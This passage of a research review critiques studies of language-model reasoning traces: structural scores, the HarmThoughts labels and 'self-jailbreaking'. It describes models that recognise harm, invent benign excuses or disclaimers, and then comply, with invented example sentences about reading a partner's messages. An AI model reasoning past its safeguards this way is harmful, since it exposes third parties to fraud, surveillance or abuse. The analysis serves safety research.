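Transitions from data to a claim or from a rebuttal to a claim count as good. Two monitoring sentences in a row, or a monitoring sentence next to a qualifier, count as bad. Neutral transitions count only towards the total.

In one example, Claude 3.7 Sonnet answered a chemistry question about how oxygen reacts in acids. Its trace had a state validity of 0.90 and a coherence of 0.76, so its score was 0.7 × 0.90 + 0.3 × 0.76, or 0.86. The answer was wrong because the argument, though tidy, rested on a false premise about reaction speed. In another example, gpt-oss-20b diagnosed a psychiatric patient correctly, but its trace was hesitant and scored 0.42.

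A small language model labels the sentences, having been trained on about 100,000 sentences labelled by larger models. To check it, three researchers labelled 400 sentences by hand. They agreed with each other at a kappa of 0.672, and the small model's macro F1 against their labels was 0.666. Kim and Yang conclude that the small model is close to the limit set by human agreement. But kappa and F1 are different scales, so the similar numbers are weak evidence for that.

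Warrants were the hardest label, with an F1 of 0.547, because they are often only implied. Qualifiers were the easiest, at 0.821, because words like "probably" mark them. The program found only 55% of rebuttals, the label a harm consideration would most likely get.

### What the correlation of 0.74 measures

Kim and Yang ran seven models on 39 benchmarks. Across the 273 combinations, the average score had a correlation of 0.74 with accuracy. Length had a correlation of only −0.15, and measures of fluency and vocabulary did little better. They did not test a classifier that reads the full text. They also tried many sets of good and bad transitions and kept the one that correlated best with accuracy, so the 0.74 is probably somewhat inflated.

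A bigger problem is that each of the 273 points is an average over a whole benchmark. On the two AIME tests, DeepSeek-R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet had almost the same score (0.581 and 0.582), even though DeepSeek-R1 got 92% of the answers right and Claude 3.7 Sonnet got 32%.

If we look at one model at a time, so that only the benchmarks differ, the correlation rises to between 0.78 and 0.91. If we instead compare the seven models within each group of benchmarks, the published averages give much lower correlations in most cases:

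| Benchmark group | Correlation across the seven models |
|---|---|
| ARC (school science) | −0.16 |
| GSM8K (school maths) | −0.05 |
| SuperGPQA (graduate subjects) | 0.29 |
| AIME (competition maths) | 0.32 |
| MMLU-Pro (broad knowledge) | 0.53 |
| MMLU (college subjects) | 0.71 |
| GPQA (hard science) | 0.92 |

Each of these figures is rough because it is based on only seven models. On ARC and GSM8K, almost every model is right more than 90% of the time, which leaves little to predict. Even so, the median is only 0.32, so the 0.74 mostly reflects differences between benchmarks. Simple maths problems can often be answered by stating the data and drawing a conclusion, and models usually get them right. Obscure history questions lead to more hedging and more errors.

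Kim and Yang also compared individual answers. On a scale from 0 to 1, correct answers scored 0.038 to 0.071 higher than incorrect ones, depending on the subject. But each subject mixes easy and hard benchmarks, and correct answers come more often from the easy ones, where scores are higher overall. We can estimate this effect for maths and logic, where the reported gap is 0.057. If every trace had its model's average score for that benchmark, correct answers would still score 0.026 higher. The remaining gap of about 0.03 is evidence that the score can help distinguish correct answers from incorrect ones.

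Comparing two answers to the same question removes the benchmark effect. On open-ended questions that both DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B had answered, GPT-4.1, acting as judge, preferred the answer with the higher score 64.4% of the time in maths, 55.8% in coding and 50.0% in creative writing. The researchers' length baseline, which picked the longer trace, agreed with GPT-4.1 36.8% of the time in maths and 44.2% in coding. Picking the shorter trace would therefore have agreed 63.2% and 55.8% of the time, almost exactly as often as the score did.

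Other structural measures have the same problem. In graphs of logic-puzzle traces, Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues (2026) found a correlation of −0.67 between graph size and the accuracy of the graph's claims, which they attribute mainly to harder puzzles producing bigger graphs. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Chain-of-Thought in Large Language Models via Topological Data Analysis*, found the opposite, that more complex structures went with higher accuracy. But they compared prompting methods, and the methods that explore more branches were also more accurate. Feng and colleagues avoided both problems by comparing one model's answers to the same question, which makes their result the most convincing of the group.

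### Sound steps towards a bad goal

All these methods look for signs of faulty reasoning. But a model can write an unsafe completion without any errors in its reasoning. A trace that works out how to read a partner's messages can contain true facts, valid inferences and an orderly plan, and the instructions may well work. The completion is unsafe because the model accepted the user's goal, which need not change the pattern of links.

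CoT2Graph's failure to detect false steps suggests that it may also miss harmful ones, because whether a step is true and whether it describes something dangerous both depend on its content.

Some signals could have the opposite meaning for safety. If a model starts to refuse, then changes its mind and helps, the refusal is the abandoned branch. Feng and colleagues removed failed branches from maths traces, but doing so here would remove the only objection in the trace. A low failed-step fraction, which is a good sign in maths, could mean that the model never considered refusing.

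Kim and Yang's score has a similar flaw. If the guess about shared phones and the closing reminder are removed from the trace about the partner's messages, the four remaining sentences are data, a rebuttal about privacy, more data and a claim. The rebuttal gets 0 for state validity, and only one of the three transitions is good, so the score is 0.7 × 0.75 + 0.3 × 0.67, or about 0.73. Without the privacy warning, the score rises to about 0.93, so in this case the model scores higher for not mentioning the harm.

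Training on such a score could make this worse. When Kim and Yang used it as the only reward in reinforcement learning, the model's reasoning shrank to a single claim with minimal evidence and no hedging. When they also rewarded length, the reasoning became well structured but irrelevant to the facts. Adding a reward for correct answers fixed both problems, and accuracy on GSM8K reached 84.7%, compared with 77.9% without the structural score. A safety version would need an equally dependable reward for safe answers, which is harder to provide because harmful requests have no answer key.

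Even for predicting correctness, a trace's form is less informative for models than for people. *Cognitive Foundations for Reasoning and Their Manifestation in LLMs* (Li, Kargupta et al., 2025) compared 192,000 traces from 18 models with 1,346 recordings of people thinking aloud. People's reasoning became incoherent when they got a problem wrong, but the models' wrong traces stayed highly coherent. A monitor that looks for incoherent reasoning could therefore miss a model that argues coherently for a harmful answer.

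The failed-step study's design is more likely to carry over to safety than its measure. Researchers could sample many traces for the same harmful request and look for structural differences between those that end in refusal and those that end in help. Because the request would be the same, its topic couldn't explain any difference in structure. To show that structure adds predictive information, they would also have to compare it with a classifier trained on the full text of the same traces.

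## HarmThoughts: labelling each sentence of traces that turn harmful

None of the methods for predicting wrong answers can distinguish a warning about harm from any other objection. *When Safety Fails Before the Answer* (Kakkar, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents HarmThoughts, a dataset labelled with that distinction in mind. It contains 1,018 reasoning traces, split into 56,931 sentences. Each sentence has one of 16 labels for its role in the trace, such as noting a risk or making an excuse for helping.

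Four open models wrote the traces: OpenThinker-7B, QwQ-32B and two sizes of DeepSeek-R1. The requests cover ten kinds of harm, including fraud, malware and violence. The models complied with many requests that made no attempt to trick them. Kakkar and colleagues still call the traces "jailbroken", a word that usually means someone tricked the model into breaking its rules.

### Sixteen labels

The table gives each label's share of all sentences in the dataset and an example sentence invented for a hypothetical trace about reading a partner's messages.

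| Group | Label | Invented example | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disabling safety | Refusal suppression | "I should refuse, but the user really wants this." | 0.5% |
| | Constraint reframing | "This is only a hypothetical, so the rule doesn't apply." | 1.2% |
| | Performative safety | "I'll explain how, with a warning about privacy." | 1.2% |
| Enabling compliance | Intent rationalization | "The user is probably just worried, so it's fine to help." | 1.4% |
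| | Persona adoption | "As a private detective, I'd start with the phone." | 0.7% |
| Executing harm | Task decomposition | "I'll cover phones first, then laptops." | 14.3% |
| | Domain knowledge | (Explains how a method works) | 39.2% |
| | Harmful verification | "Does that still work on newer phones?" | 2.8% |
| | Challenge engineering | "If the phone is locked, they'll need another way in." | 4.3% |
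| Concealing harm | Obfuscation | "The partner mustn't notice that anything has changed." | 3.5% |
| Harmless | Risk acknowledgement | "This would invade the partner's privacy." | 5.1% |
| | Safe alternative | "I could suggest an honest conversation instead." | 2.5% |
| | Compliance check | "Privacy law may forbid this." | 0.9% |
| Neutral | Intent assessment | "Why does the user want to see the messages?" | 13.8% |
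| | Ethical deliberation | "Can worry about a relationship justify this?" | 1.3% |
| | Filler | "Okay, let me see." | 7.5% |

Sentences that consider harm are mostly labelled as risk acknowledgement or compliance check. The five labels for disabling safety and enabling compliance cover sentences in which the model justifies going ahead despite a harm. These sentences make up only 5% of the dataset, or fewer than three per trace, while the model carries out the harmful task in about 60% of sentences.

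The scheme has no label for a decision. If a trace contains "So I should explain how to do it", an annotator has to choose a related label, such as task decomposition. Refusals have no label either. In one example, HarmThoughts labels a model's refusal to give instructions for trapping wild birds as risk acknowledgement, which by definition leaves open what to do. Reasons to help, such as the user's peace of mind, also have no label unless they concern the user's motive. HarmThoughts therefore records warnings and excuses, but an analyst has to work out when the model decided whether to help.

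### Where a trace enters harm

Kakkar and colleagues use the first sentence with any of the four labels for executing harm, which they call the entry point. They then sort traces by what comes just before it:

- Direct: no harmless label and no excuse
- Override: a harmless label, such as a warning, which the model then leaves behind
- Gateway: a sentence that disables safety or enables compliance
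- Override and Gateway: both

They also check whether harmless labels return just after the entry point, which they call safe recovery.

Twelve of the 1,018 traces never reach an entry point, and about 70% of the rest are Direct. The models differ in how often an excuse comes first. Gateway patterns, with or without an Override, account for about 25% of traces from the smaller DeepSeek model and 16% of those from OpenThinker. With more than 300 traces from each model, this difference is unlikely to be due to chance. But some of it may come from the requests, because the traces answer 916 different requests and so at most 102 requests went to more than one model.

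"Just before" means within five sentences, so the 70% does not mean that models usually turn to harm without any hesitation. A trace that raises a privacy concern in its first sentence and describes a method in its eighth counts as Direct, as long as the sentences in between contain no warning or excuse.

In the trace about the partner's messages, the second sentence is a warning, the third is an excuse, and the fifth is "So I should explain how to do it." If the fifth sentence is the entry point, the pattern is Override and Gateway. If the model had added five neutral sentences about the couple just before it, the pattern would be Direct, although the argument would be the same. The Direct group therefore mixes traces that never mention a harm with traces that mention one and move on, and only the latter have a point where the safety consideration drops out.

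The labels can also place the entry point too early. Kakkar and colleagues print five traces with the labels their human annotators settled on, and in all five the first label for executing harm falls on the second, third or fourth sentence. In one trace, that sentence is "Let me think through this step by step." In another, it is a remark that sexually transmitted diseases can be serious, and most of that trace reads like public health advice, with discussion of testing, condoms and vaccines.

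Only filler and remarks about the request come before these sentences, so all five traces would count as Direct. In one trace, the model plans a scam phone call for nearly thirty sentences before it offers two excuses, that the script is educational and that the user may be a writer. The pattern analysis leaves out both excuses because they come so long after the entry point.

The check for safe recovery has a similar weakness. In a trace about making a child crave a parent's approval, the model notes a risk right after the entry point, which would count as safe recovery, but then spends most of the next forty sentences on manipulative tactics.

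One wrong label can move a trace's entry point. If annotators mislabelled one harmless sentence in ten as executing harm, a trace that opened with ten harmless sentences would have about a 65% chance of a false entry point among them. The trace about the partner's messages could change from Override and Gateway to Direct if its opening sentence, "Let me think through this," were mislabelled in this way.

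Even experts often disagree about where a trace first goes wrong. In *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues, 2026), six annotators looked for the first false step in 18 solutions to hard physics problems. Pairs of annotators agreed 86% of the time on whether a solution contained an error, but only 43% of the time on the exact step. Counting answers one step apart as agreement raised this to 64%. Physics errors are probably easier to locate than the start of harm. Kakkar and colleagues report annotator agreement for sentence labels but give no figure for entry points.

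### How reliable the labels are

Twelve people took a test on telling similar labels apart, and the eight who scored above 60% became annotators. Working in two groups of four, they labelled 691 sentences from 13 traces in total. Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for more than two annotators, was 0.74 in one group and 0.80 in the other. Both figures are higher than the kappas for argument schemes.

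They may be somewhat inflated, though. Kakkar and colleagues say they developed the labels by reviewing 691 sentences from 13 traces. The matching numbers suggest that the annotators labelled these same sentences, which would mean they tested the categories on the text used to create them.

An overall kappa is also a poor measure of agreement on rare labels, which are the ones an analyst most needs when looking for a drop-out point. If the 691 sentences had the same mix of labels as the full dataset, only about 34 would be labelled as disabling safety or enabling compliance, and about four as refusal suppression. Annotators could disagree about all four and kappa would hardly change.

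Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 then labelled the full dataset for a total of $22.38. Each prompt contained the definitions, 13 examples from the human annotation and all the sentences of one trace. To validate the labels, Kakkar and colleagues compared how often each one occurred in the human sample and in the full dataset. The Jensen–Shannon divergence between the two distributions, which ranges from 0 bits (identical) to 1 bit (no overlap), was 0.035 bits. They take this as a sign of strong consistency.

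But matching totals don't show that two annotators agree. If two people each mark 10 of 100 sentences as warnings but choose completely different sentences, the divergence between their labels is 0, a perfect score. They agree on 80 sentences, fewer than the 82 expected by chance, so their kappa is about −0.11.

The appendices don't compare Claude's labels with the human annotators' labels sentence by sentence. Such a comparison would probably require new human labels, because the 13 examples in Claude's prompt seem to be the 13 traces that people had labelled.

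With examples in its prompt, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro chose the same label as Claude for 70% of sentences. That is a kappa of roughly 0.6 if Gemini used the labels in about the same proportions as Claude. This is a rough measure of how far the two models agree, because Gemini had to judge each sentence without seeing the ones around it, which accounts for some of the disagreement. The test can't show which model was right when they disagreed.

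The division into sentences also has errors. In one printed example, a single "sentence" runs to several hundred words and covers how officials spot fake documents, what could happen to the person who made them, and how to avoid being caught. The whole passage is labelled domain knowledge, so the labels don't record any warning it contains.

### Labels that depend on the ending

Some HarmThoughts labels depend on what the model writes later, so an analyst can't use them to predict how an unfinished trace will end. Kakkar and colleagues give the example of a sentence warning that an activity is illegal and could lead to prosecution. They label it risk acknowledgement if the model then refuses, and performative safety if the model then helps.

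That is a sensible way to describe a finished trace, but it makes prediction circular. Suppose 100 traces contain this exact warning and the model goes on to help in 50 of them. The annotator would label the warning as performative safety in those 50 and as risk acknowledgement in the other 50. The label would then predict the outcome perfectly, even though the wording of the warning doesn't help predict whether the model will help.

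The appendix defines performative safety differently, as a disclaimer that the model adds after deciding to comply. An annotator could apply that test without reading ahead if the decision were visible in the text. But the human labels don't follow it consistently. In the trace about the child's approval, the model lists tactics and then notes that they can be harmful. That note looks like a clear example of such a disclaimer, but the annotators labelled it risk acknowledgement.

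The label totals also support this. The dataset has 2,919 risk acknowledgements and only 678 cases of performative safety, although every trace in it is at least partly harmful. If annotators had relabelled every warning followed by harmful content as performative safety, that label should be much more common. So the label depends on the outcome only in some cases, and users of the dataset can't tell which.

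Intent rationalization may also be labelled inconsistently. Under the definitions, speculation about the user's motive is neutral until the model uses it to justify helping, so "Maybe they're just curious" can be labelled neutral or intent rationalization, depending on how an annotator reads the next few sentences. Refusal suppression is a safer label to use because the reason to refuse and the turn away from it normally appear in the same sentence, often joined by "but". Annotators can also identify constraint reframing from the sentence alone.

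Knowing the outcome can distort a judgement even when the definitions don't mention it. Yeadon and colleagues asked seven language models to check 50 sound physics solutions. When the researchers supplied a wrong answer and said it was known to be correct, the share of solutions that the models flagged as faulty rose by 58 percentage points. In 83% of the newly flagged cases, the model located the supposed error at a step in the middle of the reasoning. It had concluded that the solution was wrong and then picked a step to fault. An annotator who knows that a model ended up helping could likewise read an innocent remark as an excuse.

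The obvious remedy is to have annotators label each sentence of a trace before they see the next. Yeadon and colleagues also tried this with their models. However, each extra step is another chance for a false alarm, so longer traces collect more of them.

### No safe traces to compare with

The traces come from the training data of ReasoningShield, a model that judges whether reasoning is safe. Li, Wang and colleagues (*Reasoning Shield*, 2025) had three language models rate each trace as safe, potentially harmful or harmful. Kakkar and colleagues used a part of the data containing 4,358 traces. They excluded the 2,341 safe ones and sampled 1,018 from the rest.

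HarmThoughts can show how often a pattern appears in harmful traces, but not how often it appears in safe ones. We need both rates to tell whether the pattern is a warning sign. Suppose that 20% of harmful traces contain an excuse about the user's motive. An excuse is then a strong reason for concern if only 2% of safe traces contain one, but mildly reassuring if 40% do.

Claude labelled the existing traces for about two cents each, so filling the gap by labelling all the safe ones would cost around $50. A fair comparison would have to leave out the safe traces that answer harmless requests. Borderline cases would still be scarce, because this part of the data appears to consist of traces on which all three rating models agreed.

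A harmful trace can also lead to a safe answer, because Li and colleagues rated only the reasoning. They counted a trace that contains usable instructions as harmful even if the model then refused. One trace printed in the HarmThoughts paper considers ways to get photos off a stolen phone but ends by recommending that the user ask the owner for permission, so the answer that followed may well have been safe.

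Such mismatches are common in some models. Zhou and colleagues rated reasoning and answers separately on 313 harmful requests. The two ratings disagreed in about a quarter of cases for two of the five models they tested, but never for OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b. Unsafe reasoning with a safe answer was more common than the reverse. A drop-out point exists only in a trace that leads to an unsafe completion, so an unknown number of HarmThoughts traces don't have one.

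The difference between traces and answers also undermines one of the paper's conclusions. Kakkar and colleagues found seven requests for which one model's trace was rated harmful and another's potentially harmful. In two of these pairs, the trace with the milder rating had the larger share of harmful sentences (62.5% against 41.7% in one pair). They conclude that safe-looking outputs can hide unsafe reasoning, but the ratings apply to the traces rather than the outputs.

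But both ratings in each pair describe the reasoning, and neither rating is "safe". The result does show that the share of harmful sentences is a poor measure of how harmful a trace is. Li and colleagues' ratings depend on whether the details are specific enough to use, so one precise instruction can affect the rating more than twenty vague sentences.

### What detectors can find

Kakkar and colleagues tested programs that predict the labels from the text and programs that predict them from a model's activations, which are the numbers the model computes internally as it processes the text. The simplest program that uses activations is a linear probe, which multiplies each activation by a weight and adds up the results to score a label.

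When the only question was whether a sentence was harmful, linear probes reached a macro F1 above 0.85. With all 16 labels, the scores were much lower:

| Method | Macro F1, 16 labels |
|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B, with examples | 0.40 |
| GPT-4o, with examples | 0.41 |
| Linear probes | 0.46–0.50 |
| RoBERTa, trained on the dataset | 0.50 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, with examples | 0.56 |
| Llama-3.2-1B, trained on the dataset | 0.62 |
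| Llama-3.2-3B, trained on the dataset | 0.64 |

A small model trained for the task beat much larger models that were only prompted. The large models are from 2025 or earlier, so current ones would probably do better. Every score measures agreement with Claude's labels, and the trained models may have learned some of Claude's mistakes along with the categories.

A detector can score high on the simpler question by recognising that a trace has turned harmful, even if it can't find the sentence that turned it. About 93% of the harmful sentences in the dataset carry out or conceal the harmful task, so a detector could miss every sentence that disables safety or enables compliance, label every other sentence correctly, and still have a macro F1 of about 0.94.

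Part of the drop with 16 labels may be unavoidable. These models process text from left to right, so the activations at a warning can't contain information from later sentences. If the annotator called the warning performative because of what came later, a probe can get the label right only if the model was already likely to help when it wrote the warning. Success on such cases would therefore be interesting, but Kakkar and colleagues don't test them separately.

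HarmThoughts gives another argument that the labels correspond to something inside the models. Each label has a direction in the space of activations, and the directions for refusal suppression and risk acknowledgement are nearly at right angles. But in a space with thousands of dimensions, two randomly chosen directions are usually nearly at right angles too, so this is weak evidence that the models treat these two kinds of sentence differently.

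Finding the right passage is hard for commercial and open safety filters as well. *TRACE* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a safety benchmark, contains 5,000 sets of a request, a trace and an answer. About 46% of the traces are unsafe, so this dataset does have a safe group. Each safety label comes with a passage quoted as evidence. The best of 18 filters scored an F1 of 84% when judging whether a trace was unsafe, but only 15% when its quoted evidence was compared word by word with the reference. The second score is probably too harsh, because different passages can justify the same verdict, but a filter that judges a trace correctly may still be unable to point to the reason.

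### A dataset with mostly safe answers

Chacón Menke, Phan and Kamioka (2025), in *Annotating the Chain-of-Thought*, started from about 500 harmful requests and kept traces whatever the outcome. Four open models wrote the 52,473 sentences, and each sentence can have up to three labels from a list of 20 behaviours. The behaviours fall into six groups:

- interpreting the request and the user
- assessing safety and risk
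- ordinary thinking, such as stating a fact or planning the next step
- moving towards a safe response
- moving towards harmful compliance
- filler and anything else

Most of the final answers were safe. Their average harmfulness was 0.223 on a scale from 0 to 1, and half scored 0.008 or less. Chacón Menke and colleagues measured how strongly each behaviour was associated with harmful answers using Cohen's d, which expresses the difference between two averages in standard deviations. It ranged from −1.45 for suggesting a safe alternative to +1.28 for giving details of a harmful method.

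By the usual rule of thumb, an effect size beyond 0.8 in either direction is large. But these two are hardly surprising, because a trace that spells out a harmful method already contains much of the unsafe answer, and one that plans a safe alternative already contains much of a refusal. Both labels describe what the model is about to say, so they don't show that the structure of its reasoning matters.

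Differences between models may account for part of the effects. In the two older DeepSeek models, about 20% of sentences detail a harmful method, compared with 4% to 6% in the two newer models. The newer models also suggest safe alternatives two to three times as often. The effect sizes appear to pool all four models, and if so, they partly compare cautious models with less cautious ones. Kim and Yang's correlation between structure and accuracy had the same weakness because it pooled easy and hard benchmarks.

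The labels need checking too. Gemini 2.0 Flash assigned them all, and Chacón Menke and colleagues don't report how well they agree with human annotators' labels. The model's prompt also included the first five sentences of the final answer, which showed how each trace had turned out. Some of the definitions reduce this problem. The label closest to performative safety applies only if a sentence notes a risk while giving harmful details, which an annotator can check without reading ahead.

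Unlike HarmThoughts, this dataset has labels for decisions. The models stated an intention to refuse or act safely in 5,304 sentences, but an intention to comply in only 168. Most answers were safe, which explains only part of the difference. The older 8B DeepSeek model gave details of harmful methods in 4,285 sentences but said that it intended to comply in only 41. An analyst usually won't find a line like "So I should explain how to do it" and will have to infer the decision from what the model starts to write.

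## Self-jailbreaking: when an assumption overrides a recognised harm

Models often write down an excuse before complying with a harmful request. *Self-Jailbreaking*, a 2025 study by Zheng-Xin Yong and Stephen Bach of Brown University, examines these excuses. In one example, a user asks for a plan to steal customers' credit card details from a shop. The model notes that this is a problem. It then supposes that the user may be a security professional testing the shop's defences, although the user had not mentioned security work, and helps.

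People who want to get past a model's safeguards often invent stories like this one. Yong and Bach call it self-jailbreaking when the model invents the story itself, without the user trying to trick it.

### Nine models and 313 requests

The study covers nine open models with 0.6 billion to 32 billion parameters. Each began as a model that refused nearly all harmful requests, and its developers then trained it to reason on material such as maths, science or code. Yong and Bach gave the models the 313 prompts of StrongReject, a benchmark of plainly harmful requests, and set the reasoning length to 500 tokens (words or pieces of words).

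GPT-5 scored each answer from 1 (no help) to 5 (expert help), and answers scoring 2 or more counted as unsafe. The models gave unsafe answers less than 5% of the time before the reasoning training and 60% to 95% of the time after it. The threshold is low, because a score of 2 includes answers that are mostly unhelpful but contain one useful detail.

GPT-5 also picked out the self-jailbreaking sentences in each trace. To check it, Yong and Bach labelled about 8,300 sentences from 250 traces by hand. GPT-5 found 93.0% of the traces that contained such a sentence, and 93.9% of the traces it flagged did contain one. Its F1 for individual sentences was 89.7%.

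Depending on the model, 20% to 60% of unsafe answers came after a trace with at least one self-jailbreaking sentence. GPT-5 found no such sentence in the traces for the rest, so something else must explain those answers. The study doesn't report how often these nine models wrote a self-jailbreaking sentence and then refused, so we can't tell how strongly such a sentence predicts an unsafe answer.

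In more than 85% of the self-jailbreaking cases, the model also correctly stated in its trace that the request was harmful or illegal. This figure is high partly because GPT-5's instructions defined self-jailbreaking as rationalising by a model that clearly understands the harm, so traces that didn't show that understanding shouldn't have counted.

Yong and Bach also asked the models whether each StrongReject prompt was safe or unsafe, and the models answered correctly 95% to 99% of the time. But every prompt was harmful, so a model that always answered "unsafe" would have scored 100%. The traces are better evidence that the models recognised the harm, because the models mentioned it there without being asked.

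### A guess in place of evidence

When a model writes that a request is illegal or would hurt somebody, it has answered the side effects question, and the answer counts against helping. In self-jailbreaking, the model then replaces that answer by making an assumption that removes the harm, for example that the user is only testing the shop's defences, so no customer would lose money.

Nothing in the request supports the second answer, which the model usually introduces with "maybe". Almost any request might come from somebody harmless. That guess would justify helping only if it were likely enough to outweigh the damage if it is wrong, and the model doesn't weigh the two in its traces.

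Often the assumption about the user wouldn't justify the answer even if it were true. A student of extremism may need to know how extremist websites recruit people, but doesn't need a guide to setting one up. An annotator should record this problem separately from the lack of evidence for the assumption, because it remains even when the user really is a student.

Yong and Bach sorted 100 self-jailbreaking traces from five of the models into six kinds of excuse. They don't use argument schemes, so the matches in this table are an interpretation, and some excuses could fit more than one scheme. The examples are invented and refer to the request about reading a partner's messages.

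| Kind of excuse | Invented example | Scheme it resembles | Question left open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benign intent | "The user is probably just worried." | Inference to the best explanation | Does another motive explain the request better? |
| Educational purposes | "They may want to learn about phone security." | Practical reasoning with a new goal | Would a safer answer serve that goal? |
| Hypothetical situation | "This is only a what-if question." | Argument from classification | Does the request support that label? |
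| Fictional scenario | "It could be for a novel." | Argument from classification | Does a novel need instructions that work? |
| Positive rationalisation | "The truth might save the relationship." | Argument from positive consequences | Do bad consequences outweigh the good ones? |
| Legal speculation | "It may be legal where they live." | Argument from an exceptional case | Does the exception exist, and does it apply here? |

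Benign intent, hypothetical situations and positive rationalisation were among the most common kinds. The guess in the invented trace that the partner "probably wouldn't mind" fits none of the six kinds well, because it concerns the victim rather than the user or the task.

Traces about harmless requests contain the same argument schemes, so an annotator has to both name the schemes and check their premises against the request to find self-jailbreaking.

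### Measuring the change inside the model

Yong and Bach then tested whether the excuses change a model's activations. They looked for two directions in activation space, one for the model's tendency to comply and one for the request's perceived harmfulness.

The compliance direction is the difference between a model's average activations when it is told to help with everything and when it is told to decline everything. Both averages are computed over 100 questions that touch on safety, such as how to kill a Python process (stop a program). The perceived-harm direction is computed in the same way, except that the model is told to classify every request as unsafe or every request as safe. The effect of a sentence is how far the activations move along a direction from the sentence's start to its end.

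One example is a 26-sentence trace by s1.1-7B, a model trained on 1,000 science and puzzle problems. The user wants to create a website that promotes white supremacy. In the sixth sentence, the model writes that promoting hate is illegal in many places. In the seventh, it raises the possibility of refusing but also suggests a mock website for education. It later introduces the assumption that the user is curious, then that the user is a student or a content creator. At sentences containing such excuses, compliance tended to rise and perceived harm to fall.

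This trace is harder to analyse than the invented one because safety concerns keep recurring. In sentence 16, about the student, the model responds to a worry about misuse. In sentence 20 it says it needs to be cautious, and in sentence 21 it plans to give general information with warnings. The drop-out point is sentence 16 if the need for caution affects only the warnings, but sentence 20 if it also bears on whether to help.

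The harm described in the trace also changes along the way, which a program that counted warnings would miss. The people the website would target appear only where the trace repeats the request. Towards the end, the most specific warning is that whoever runs the site could go to prison.

To test causation, Yong and Bach used 102 cases they had annotated by hand. They stopped the model at a self-jailbreaking sentence, kept everything before it the same, and had the model rewrite the sentence until GPT-5 no longer classed it as self-jailbreaking.

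| Sentence | Change in compliance | Change in perceived harm |
|---|---|---|
| Self-jailbreaking | +3.1 ± 0.8 | −2.9 ± 0.4 |
| Replacement | −0.2 ± 0.7 | +0.1 ± 0.5 |

The excuse clearly causes the difference, but the test measures the model's activations, not its answers. After a model writes "maybe it's for a story", its activations will reflect those words whether or not it acts on them. *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (2025) regenerates traces from each sentence onwards to test whether a visible change of mind alters the answer.

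In another experiment, Yong and Bach did change the model's answers. Without intervention, s1.1-7B followed its excuse with an outline of how to carry out the request in about 90% of cases. Pushing its activations towards perceived harm just after the excuse made it refuse more often, and stronger pushes produced more refusals. Perceived harm can therefore control the answer. But the same push would probably cause refusals in traces with no excuse, so the experiment doesn't show how much the excuse contributed.

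The results for the six kinds of excuse fit the argument analysis fairly well. Legal speculation lowered perceived harm the least, by 1.9, while assuming benign intent lowered it by 4.1. A legal exception would affect only whether the act is illegal, not how much it harms the victim.

The changes in perceived harm are more trustworthy than its absolute levels, which depended on how Yong and Bach computed the harm direction. Before the trace began, the StrongReject prompts registered as safe when the direction came from activations during the model's responses, but as clearly unsafe when it came from activations during the prompts. With both methods, perceived harm fell at the excuses.

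### Does the signal recover?

A safety signal that drops at one sentence may recover later. The Concept Walk, the method in *Mapping Faithful Reasoning in Language Models*, tracks the signal through the rest of the trace. The flaws that the researchers insert into the reasoning include something very close to self-jailbreaking. In one case, the model is about to refuse to make a playlist celebrating fascist history when they insert the argument that it can make the playlist because musical taste is subjective.

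The researchers tested Qwen3-4B, a small open model, on synthetic requests to a music assistant. They averaged the model's activations over each step and measured how closely this average lined up with the difference between unsafe and safe prompts. The signal stayed changed only in "hard" cases, where the insertion changed the model's decision.

This suggests that an excuse matters when the signal fails to recover, which can't be detected by measuring the signal only before and after one sentence. The evidence for harmful requests is limited, though, because the main results come from harmless requests and few unsafe ones remained after filtering. The researchers also chose their direction by how well removing it stopped refusals, so the signal may track refusal as much as harm.

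Two other studies place the drop outside the reasoning. Yin, Leong and colleagues (2025), in *Refusal Falls off a Cliff*, trained a linear probe to predict refusal from a model's activations. In poorly aligned models, the refusal score rose to a high plateau, then fell sharply at the last few tokens, which mark the end of the trace. If the probe measures an intention to refuse, the excuses in the middle of the trace didn't remove that intention.

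But the probe may be detecting harmful topics rather than refusal, because its training examples of refusal all came from harmful requests and its other examples came from ordinary conversations. In that case, the high score means that the model still registers the harm, which agrees with the 85% figure. Yin and colleagues also rescaled all traces to the same length, which could blur a dip at a single sentence. And when they cut the reasoning short and forced an answer, the models refused more often, so the reasoning does seem to make refusal less likely.

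*First Token Matters* (Yang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) compares reasoning models with related models that answer directly. The refusal signals were fairly similar while the models read a harmful prompt, but at the first token of output, where the trace begins, the reasoning model's signal fell well below the other's. Forcing the trace to open with a single safety-related token, such as "Safety", cut unsafe answers on StrongReject from 49.2% to 20.1% for one DeepSeek model and from 37.4% to 4.5% for another.

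The opening matters, even though the model hasn't yet written any excuse. But at that point, one of the two kinds of model is starting its refusal, while the other is only starting its reasoning. Yang and colleagues found that most outputs open with a word like "Okay" or "Alright", even when the model goes on to refuse, so the early drop doesn't determine whether the model refuses.

### Warnings as permission

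*When Models Outthink Their Safety* (Mao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses a similar term, Self-Jailbreak, for a wider group of failures. It divides each trace into three stages: risk awareness, risk analysis and response strategy. A failure is classed as Self-Jailbreak if the model recognises the risk in the first stage but still gives an unsafe answer, and as Harm Misidentification if it never recognises the risk.

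They tested several models on 2,000 prompts from WildJailbreak, a collection that includes requests disguised to get past safeguards. Self-Jailbreak was the main cause of unsafe answers in every model and accounted for 93.7% of them in DeepSeek-R1. Mao and colleagues divide it into three categories:

- Warning (57% to 59% of cases): the model assumes that a disclaimer is enough to make helping acceptable.
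- Benign Reframing (37% to 41%): the model reinterprets the user's intent as harmless.
- Logical Fallacies (2% to 5%): the model gets tangled in complicated or contradictory conditions in the prompt.

Only Benign Reframing comes close to Yong and Bach's definition. It made up 41% of DeepSeek-R1's Self-Jailbreak cases, or about 38% of all its unsafe answers, which is within Yong and Bach's range of 20% to 60%. The match is still loose because a disguised prompt may already contain the harmless story, in which case the model accepts the user's bad premise instead of inventing one.

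Reasoning in the Warning category doesn't depend on a guess about the user. The model recognises the harm and answers the side effects question with a promise to mention it. Khursheed and colleagues label this reversal, in which a disclaimer becomes a reason to help. A warning might deter a user whose plan would harm them, but it does little to protect a third party whom the user means to harm.

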